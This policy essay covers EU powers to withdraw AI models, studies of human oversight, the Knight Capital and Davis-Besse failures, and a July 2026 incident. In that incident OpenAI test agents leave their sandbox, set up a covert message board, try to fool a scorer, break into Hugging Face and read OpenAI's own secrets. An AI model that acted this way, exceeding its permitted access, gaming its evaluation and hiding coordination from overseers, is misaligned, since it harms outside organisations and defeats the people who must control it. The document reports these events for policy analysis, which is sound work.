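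Providers can show they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission says most relevant providers have signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is close to the later UN definition.

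A signatory has to turn this definition into something it can measure. It writes scenarios of how people might lose control, then tests the model for relevant capabilities, such as evading oversight or copying itself, and for tendencies such as resisting changes to its goals. It sets capability tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and decides which would make the risk unacceptable. It must also add a safety margin, because tests may underestimate a model and safeguards may fail.

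In a hypothetical case, a provider decides the risk is unacceptable once a model can copy itself to an outside server in 10% of attempts. The model succeeds in 6% of test attempts. The provider knows that earlier tests found only about half of what its models could do, so it doubles the figure to 12% and treats the limit as crossed. Under the Code, it may not proceed until it makes the risk acceptable. In the meantime, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

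This is a real trigger, but the company that wants to sell the model chooses the 10%, runs the tests and sets the margin. The Code does provide some checks. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, gets an unredacted copy of the company's safety framework and a report on each model. Outside evaluators take part in some tests. Under the Code's preferred arrangement, an executive who doesn't run research or product development monitors systemic risk, so that at least one senior person isn't responsible for meeting a launch date.

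The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents but none for stopping them. A signatory has two days from learning of its model's involvement to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. These periods are reasonable if the regulator wants to learn from an accident, but five days is a long time if it wants to interrupt one. The Code lists "high velocity" among the features of systemic risk because harm may outpace the measures meant to reduce it.

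### Who can have a model withdrawn

The Commission alone enforces these rules, through the AI Office. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

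The evidence the Commission needs depends on what it requests. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall sets no such test, so a request need only meet the general condition of being necessary and appropriate. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model, after consulting a board of member states' representatives, if the provider's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation.

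*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluating models, allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights and to the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without these powers, an outside overseer would see only what the company chooses to show.

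Article 93 sets no deadline. Normally, the AI Office asks for information, may evaluate the model, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and then makes its request. If the provider offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Before being fined, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks sound at first sight. This emergency route could be much quicker, but the regulation gives no timeframe for it.

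Ten weeks after the AI Office gained its powers, it was still gathering information, which gives some idea of the normal pace. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes this remark as new in connection with specific incidents. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations that summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according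 to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

The Commission may also have been gathering information about something the Act doesn't cover. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and lawyers told of the case argue that this exempts testing. The Code supports the opposite view, since its signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. The better argument for the Commission is that a provider that sells a model must have managed the risks of developing it, so the Commission can ask about a test once the model, or one built from it, is on sale.

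Even with a clear legal basis, withdrawal and recall would have practical limits, because these powers come from product safety law and only control what is on the market. They can take a model away from European customers, but they would not stop a copy running in the developer's laboratory in California, and they cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. American lawmakers, by contrast, have proposed a power to order a model shut down. The AI Office is also short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 in the safety unit alone.

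### Do human overseers correct the machine?

Article 14 assumes that a person with the right information and a working override will notice when the AI system is wrong. Ben Green examined that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. The policies could therefore make things worse by giving governments an excuse to adopt faulty software and shifting the blame for its errors onto front-line staff.

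Later experiments have tested the assumption in settings the Act covers. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports one in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

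In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. The comparison rules out the explanation that participants were already prejudiced and the AI merely agreed with them. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people up to 13% more likely to pick candidates who went against the stereotype for a job. This modest gain suggests that a prompt to reflect can help.

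Article 26 requires overseers to be trained, but trained people can still be misled by an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small and used no real patients, but its participants were closer to the competent, trained overseer described in Article 26 than most officials will be.

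Other evidence favours oversight, and the best of it comes from real workplaces. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline use a computer's risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. For a time, a software fault made the system show wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. In a later study of the same county, Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that the software alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

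A 2025 German study of breast screening (Eisemann et al.) covered 463,094 women. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, without calling back more women for further tests. This is good evidence for combining doctors with AI, but weaker evidence for Article 14, because some of the gain came from the AI catching doctors' mistakes and the radiologists chose when to use it.

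The results are less contradictory than they look. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. The hotline staff had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they knew things the score left out. The doctors in Pakistan and the recruiters in the other experiments had little beyond the case itself and the machine's output, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait was in much the same position. People correct a machine when they have separate evidence and time to consider it, and Article 14 doesn't guarantee them either.

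### Formal and effective compliance in a hiring system

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group receives 1,000 applications for nursing posts, and its software rejects 800. Forty of those 800 should have had an interview but were rejected because the software marks people down for career breaks, a flaw nobody has noticed.

The group could comply on paper by making its personnel manager the overseer. The manager takes a half-day course and sees each applicant's score beside an "override" button. Checking all 800 rejections at 30 seconds each takes under seven hours. The manager disagrees with a handful, mostly because of spelling, and the career-break problem remains. An inspector using a checklist would find few faults, because everything in Article 14 is present.

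A more effective arrangement is to check fewer applications, but more thoroughly. Experienced ward managers spend 20 minutes on each of 60 rejections chosen at random from the 800, and decide whether they would interview the applicant before they see the score. This order matters because, as *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024) found, wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgement. If 40 of the 800 rejections are mistakes, a sample of 60 will contain about three on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 4%. Even if the ward managers recognise only half the mistakes they see, the chance that they catch none is about one in five, and they get another try in the next hiring round.

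| Duty | Formal compliance | Effective compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | The overseer has read the manual | Reviewers compare the software's rejections with their own judgements |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A slide in the training course | Reviewers decide before seeing the score, and planted errors show how many they catch |
| Override | A button beside each score | Reviewers have time to read, and no target that punishes disagreement |
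| Stop | A button in the settings | Ward managers may suspend the software, and staff have practised shortlisting by hand |
| Assign competent people | A name on a chart | People who have hired nurses, with hours set aside |

The effective version takes 20 hours, three times as long as the formal one. A sample can expose a pattern but will probably miss a single strange rejection, so applicants still need a way to ask a person to look again. But the group learns whether its overseers are effective, which it cannot learn from the formal version.

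### Why keep a duty with weak evidence behind it?

Green responded to the evidence by proposing that institutions bear the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. Some uses that the AI Act permits with an overseer would probably fail this demanding standard.

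The experiments are not a reason to drop the Act's oversight duty in the meantime, because they mostly measure how well people catch errors one at a time. Article 14 also requires measures that are useful even if people are bad at this. Without a legal duty, a supplier could leave a welfare office with no way to suspend a faulty benefits system. A manager who is poor at spotting a single unfair rejection can still act when a journalist reports 200 of them. The logs and overrides also give courts and regulators a record to examine afterwards.

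Fairness is another argument for human oversight. Someone who loses a benefit should be able to find a person with the power to restore it, even if that person makes mistakes. But a named overseer who had 30 seconds and no separate evidence is there mainly to take the blame. That would only appear to satisfy the *tracing* condition from the weapons debate, because the overseer could not have understood what was going wrong.

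So the duty is worth keeping as a minimum, as long as regulators don't accept it as proof that a risky system is safe. They could ask deployers for the results of planted-error tests instead of training certificates. If an overseer catches almost none of the errors, regulators could treat that as a fault in the system that must be fixed or that justifies suspending it. The postponement to December 2027 gives them a year to work out how to apply these checks.

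## Two earlier failures to stop in time: Knight Capital and the Davis-Besse reactor

Two well-documented failures in other industries show how people who can stop a dangerous process can still stop it too late. In August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to halt a faulty trading program and lost more than $460 million. Its staff had only minutes to act and no plan. In November 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The NRC had clear legal authority to do this, but it wanted proof that only a shutdown could provide, so it let the reactor run until February with a hole in its lid that nobody had noticed.

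### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. The fullest account of the failure is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

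The trouble began with Power Peg, code that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

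From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them, so nobody acted before the market opened at 9:30.

Once trading began, the seven updated servers worked properly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had its counter. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, this server would buy them and then keep buying. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

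Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The trades went into an account that collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly trace them. While they looked for the cause, the router stayed connected to the market. Engineers trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg as well.

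Knight took about 134 minutes from the first email to stop the router, and it lost nothing in the first 89. Someone who understood one of the emails during that time could have prevented the whole loss. After 9:30, the quickest remedy was to disconnect the router without waiting for a diagnosis, but Knight had given its engineers no guidance on when to do that. SMARS normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and customers were waiting for their orders, so it is understandable that the engineers tried to repair it first.

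Software could have stopped the trading much sooner than any engineer. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the trades were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Its unwanted positions, long and short combined, grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have blocked orders after roughly one second. Knight knew how to build such a control, because it already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

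### Which trading controls act without a human decision

American law already required Knight to have automatic limits. The SEC adopted the market access rule in 2010, and it took effect in July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

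Knight completed its compliance paperwork, but did so badly. Its compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS failed. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than the rule requires. After a different system lost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on leftover test data, Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could also send bad orders. The same gap between formal and effective compliance could arise under the EU AI Act.

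The SEC fined Knight $12 million, about as much as the firm had lost, on average, every 70 seconds during the failure. According to the SEC (2013), this was its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss harmed the firm far more than the fine did, and within a year Knight's parent company had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

European rules that have applied since 2018 also require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which would have helped Knight identify the source of its orders. But cancelling orders doesn't undo trades, and Knight's orders were executed almost at once, so a kill switch would have helped only if it had also stopped the router from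 sending more.

Exchanges have a separate safeguard for the market as a whole. In the United States, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except near the end of the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. These thresholds date from 2013, but an earlier version of the safeguard was in force when Knight failed. It didn't help, because Knight was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts, so the index barely moved.

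| Control | What sets it off | Does a person have to decide to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | An order would exceed a preset limit or looks mistaken | No, software must block the order |
| EU kill functionality | The firm decides to cancel its orders | Usually |
| EU limit on repeated executions | An algorithm has run a preset number of times | No, but a named person must restart it |
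| US market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% | No |

People still control the automatic safeguards by choosing the limits beforehand. The EU's limit on repeated executions is a particularly good design because it stops the system automatically and requires human judgement only to restart it, when there is time to think.

A badly chosen limit can itself do harm. In January 2016 China introduced rules that halted trading across the market when prices fell by 5% and again at 7%. The halts closed the markets early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rules that week amid complaints that traders were rushing to sell before the next halt.

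### A draft shutdown order and a later date

At Davis-Besse the danger developed far more slowly. The reactor's steel vessel had a lid about six inches thick, and 69 tubes called nozzles ran through it to hold the rods that controlled the nuclear reaction. In early 2001 another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks running around some of its nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, the nozzle could shoot out of the lid and cooling water would escape through the hole. If the backup systems then failed, the reactor core could melt.

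In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect the nozzles by 31 December, which meant shutting the reactors down, or to explain why they could safely wait. Operators agreed to inspect ten of the reactors in time, and one more got a 19-day extension. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March.

Hubert Bell, the NRC's inspector general, later reconstructed what happened in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). On 16 November the director of the office that oversees reactors sent a draft shutdown order to senior officials, with a covering memo that described running a plant beyond 31 December without the inspection as "unacceptable". The agency's lawyers did not object. One version of the NRC's *Order Modifying License* included the words "effective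 immediately".

The commissioners' assistants then asked why the reactor would be safe on 31 December and unsafe a few days later. The staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the date for practical reasons. There were few inspection crews, and one engineer thought the country had only two sets of the necessary equipment. The date wasn't binding either, as an NRC official later insisted in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002).

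Around 27 November an NRC manager phoned FirstEnergy's president, mentioned the draft order and asked what the company could offer instead. The next day FirstEnergy proposed to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F and take several other precautions. NRC staff discussed the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, three people wanted to issue the order. The second vote was on the narrower question of whether a nozzle was likely to shoot out before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. On 29 November the director accepted the later shutdown date.

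Some of the precautions were worth little. One NRC official told Congress's audit agency, GAO (then the General Accounting Office), that they were "window dressing", according to its report *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The staff valued a promise to dedicate an operator to starting the emergency cooling, but learned after accepting the offer that the operator would also have other duties.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002 and found cracks in five nozzles, none of them an immediate danger. During repairs in March, workers discovered that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel of the lid. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. The lining was not designed to do so, and it had begun to bulge and crack. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have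 lasted 2 to 13 months from the day of the shutdown.

Signs of a leak had been appearing for years. FirstEnergy had cleaned boric acid out of its air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and filters in the radiation monitors had clogged hundreds of times, sometimes with rust. NRC inspectors at the plant knew about both problems but didn't understand what they meant, and the NRC continued to rate FirstEnergy a good performer. Bell (2004) noted in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that NRC management had acknowledged an "institutional failure" in its oversight of the plant's refuelling in 2000.

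The effect of the six-week extension is less clear. The NRC (2004) maintained that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. In 2007 NRC staff learned of an analysis that concluded the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, an earlier shutdown might have revealed it while it was small. But FirstEnergy had commissioned that analysis for a dispute with its insurer, and years of rust and acid deposits fit a slower process better.

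### Did the owner's costs decide it?

Bell found that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown drove the decision "in large part". The company had told senior officials about the expense, and the director told Bell it was right to consider such costs as long as safety came first. Reducing unnecessary burdens on plant owners was one of the NRC's official goals.

The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this finding on behalf of all the commissioners. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) wrote that the staff had considered costs only after agreeing unanimously that there was no significant safety concern. The cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. Because nobody had known about the hole, Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to hold it against the staff.

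The chairman was right about hindsight, but his point about unanimity was weaker. Steven Long, a risk analyst, was one of the three who had voted for the order. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent*, Long (2003) agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to shoot out by February but denied that this meant there was no significant safety concern. He also recalled that the managers, who outnumbered the technical reviewers in the room, had opposed the order in the first vote, while the reviewers had wanted it.

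GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the claim about costs. The NRC had kept no minutes of the meeting and took a year to write down its reasons, a failing that Meserve accepted. Costs clearly influenced the dates under discussion, but it is impossible to establish whether they outweighed safety, mainly because the NRC kept such poor records.

### A risk estimate that made waiting look cheap

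The NRC also relied on a calculation. It put the chance of a nozzle failing and letting out cooling water at 0.02 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the core at 0.0027. Multiplying them gives

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500.

NRC guidance generally ruled out changes that added 0.00001 a year or more, so GAO concluded that the risk was over five times too high. The NRC replied that GAO had left out the last step. The reactor would run for only about seven extra weeks, or 0.13 of a year, and spreading the risk over the whole year reduced it to about 0.000005. (The multiplication actually gives 0.000007, which is still under the limit.)

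Long saw that by treating the extension separately, the NRC had ignored the time the reactor had already run since the agency asked for inspections, about 150 days. The same method gives a risk of 0.000022 for that period, more than twice the limit, so it would not have justified waiting until December in the first place. If each extension is assessed separately, any extension of up to 67 days would pass at this level of risk, however many had come before it.

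If the estimate was right, though, waiting was reasonable. Replacement electricity for seven weeks would have cost FirstEnergy about $26 million, judging by what it paid during an ordinary refuelling. If a meltdown would cost $500 billion, a 7-in-a-million chance of one gives an expected loss of $3.5 million, far less than the cost of shutting down. But the estimate left out corrosion, and GAO's consultants thought its uncertainty probably made it of questionable value. The decision therefore depended on what the NRC should assume when it couldn't trust its estimate.

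### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Under the rules, FirstEnergy had to show that its reactor was safe. The NRC may act whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" of safety, without proving that anything is broken. But Bell found that the staff seemed to want "absolute proof" of a problem before they would shut a plant down. Meserve denied this, but the director told Bell that the legal basis for a shutdown order was doubtful without certainty that there were cracks, even though the agency's lawyers disagreed. By 2004 the NRC had issued one order in 28 years to shut down an operating plant, after inspectors found control room staff asleep.

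The NRC already had strong evidence that Davis-Besse was leaking. It was one of seven reactors of the same make, and the other six had all cracked and leaked. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for such cases, puts the chance that the seventh would do the same at 7 in 8. FirstEnergy's own analysis estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking, and its licence allowed no leaks of this kind. But the NRC could not be certain without an inspection, which required a shutdown, a problem GAO called a "Catch-22".

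There are good reasons to make a regulator prove its case. A shutdown costs money and, in an Ohio winter, might have strained the electricity supply. An agency that could close any plant on suspicion might abuse the power or yield to public alarm. But FirstEnergy ran the reactor and knew far more about its condition than the NRC did. The NRC later complained that it had to rely on plant owners for complete and accurate information, and that FirstEnergy's information was inconsistent with what its own task force later found. This is a strong argument for making the owner prove the plant is safe, because the owner would then have a reason to look for problems instead of a reason to avoid finding them.

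The NRC did reverse the burden of proof once workers had found the hole. FirstEnergy then needed the agency's approval to restart the reactor (NRC, 2002). Approval took two years, and the shutdown and repairs cost about $640 million.

Knight and the NRC had very different problems, but in both cases the dangerous process would continue unless somebody decided otherwise.

| | Knight Capital | Davis-Besse |
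|---|---|---|
| Capability | Staff could disconnect the router | The plant shut down routinely to refuel |
| Authority | No guidance on who should disconnect it, or when | The director could sign an order |
| Information | Unread emails and a confusing screen | Strong evidence from similar reactors, no direct look |
| Willingness | Engineers tried to repair it first | Managers preferred a compromise |
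| Time available | Seconds or minutes | Months |
| If nobody decided | Trading continued | The reactor kept running |

Changing what the last row describes would have helped in both cases. Knight needed a limit that cut off trading automatically, much as an emergency shutdown system stops a process in a chemical plant. The NRC needed a deadline after which the reactor could not run unless the owner had produced specified evidence. Such a deadline limits how long the reactor can run without anyone knowing its condition. The date will always be somewhat arbitrary, and people can always ask why the day after is worse than the day before, but they could ask the same about any later date. When deciding whether to grant an extension, the regulator should therefore count the risk already run.

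### Where the comparisons with AI break down

Knight's case supports automatic triggers for AI agents, but a trading limit is easy to define because a router's errors all show up in shares and dollars. An agent that breaks into another company's computers may use the same commands as one doing authorised maintenance. Developers can usefully limit things they can count, such as money spent, accounts opened or computing power used, but those limits will miss harm that stays within them.

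Power Peg couldn't respond to the engineers by hiding its trades or moving to another server. It could reach the market only through Knight's connections, so cutting them would have stopped the trading. Cutting an AI agent's connections may not be enough if it has left programs running elsewhere. Knight also bore most of the loss itself, which gave it a strong reason to stop the trading. An AI company may bear only a small part of the harm its model does to others, which would give it less reason to stop.

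The NRC had powers that most governments lack over AI. Every reactor needed a licence, stood in a known place and had resident inspectors. The EU AI Act leaves much of the burden of proof with the Commission, which needs a supporting evaluation before it can demand measures against a systemic risk. Lawmakers who want the power to order shutdowns, such as the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act in the United States, also have to decide who bears the burden of proof and what they must show.

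AI developers would find it harder than FirstEnergy to carry the whole burden of proof. Once the reactor was off, workers could inspect the nozzles and measure the cracks. A developer can test a paused model further, but no existing test can show that it will behave safely in every situation. A rule requiring proof of safety could therefore keep a model off indefinitely, and a regulator under pressure to avoid that might accept weak evidence. The rule would have to specify in advance which tests and safeguards are enough to restart a model, and how long that permission lasts. It would also need short deadlines, because a new model may replace the old one before a two-year review like the one at Davis-Besse is finished.

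## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was technically able to stop the agents at any point. In late May, its staff had noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a security alert to one of the tests and advised against stopping it, saying this was unnecessary. OpenAI began shutting the tests down on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

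OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is the fullest account of the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed the agents' messages and transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations.

### What the agents were trying to do

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without unrestricted internet access.

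About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with its normal safeguards.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave notes in Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some handed out assignments, and others urged agents that had nearly used up their computing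 budget to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest.

OpenAI at first thought the agents were trying to steal the answers. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found the flag, and that they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about fooling that scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

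Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. But over 90% of the 533 agents already using the board joined in when the attack began. The agents got through both companies' defences by combining previously unknown software flaws with access credentials, some of which other people had left exposed on the internet.

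### The warnings before the break-in

The message board began during training, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found it and started leaving their own notes. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around then, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

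OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the first security response in July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, goes further and writes that the team in May decided not to interfere or report the information to more senior staff. OpenAI has not confirmed that anyone made such a decision. The team may have told a manager who did nothing, or taken what it saw for an ordinary bug.

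On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, but responders seem to have discovered this only in July.

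OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so the staff may have taken signs of hacking as evidence that the test was working. If so, they needed a rule to distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking the company's own network.

The agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it on 4 July. The next day responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used, which also wiped the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July.

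The repair, a clean copy of Artifactory, addressed the software but not the models' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and it later found that training had rewarded some behaviour of this kind. An agent reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon agents had a new message board.

### The break-in and the two investigations

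On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and posted them on the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents extracted secret data from a Hugging Face *worker*, one of the programs that process the datasets users upload. At 16:07 UTC they ran a command of their own on a worker. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to administrative access across several clusters, or groups of connected machines. In all, they ran code on 41 workers and copied four private code repositories.

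Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by locking out the remaining agents. OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not know at the time that there was an attack.

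Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, identified the intruder as an autonomous AI system but could not say which model it used. The company turned to AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

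Hugging Face could expel the agents from its machines but could not switch them off, because they were running at OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained further access to OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. This is close to the scenario Colgan and colleagues describe, in which an AI system uses a developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer.

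OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July it called the company to have them revoked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which was how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI finished blocking ExploitGym that day.

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, it credited its security team with discovering the activity internally and did not mention the warnings in May and June. Those warnings became public in August. Even then, OpenAI's two accounts differed slightly. It conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote in the accompanying summary that they "should have".

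OpenAI still had to shut down the research model. By 23 July, the day lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, staff had reported that nothing was running on that family of models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. OpenAI gives both dates but doesn't explain what was still running between them. On 29 July it shut down the last known copy, a saved version that had been handling a little traffic. This was ten days after the alert of 19 July, even though OpenAI had full control of its own data centres.

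### How late was the stop?

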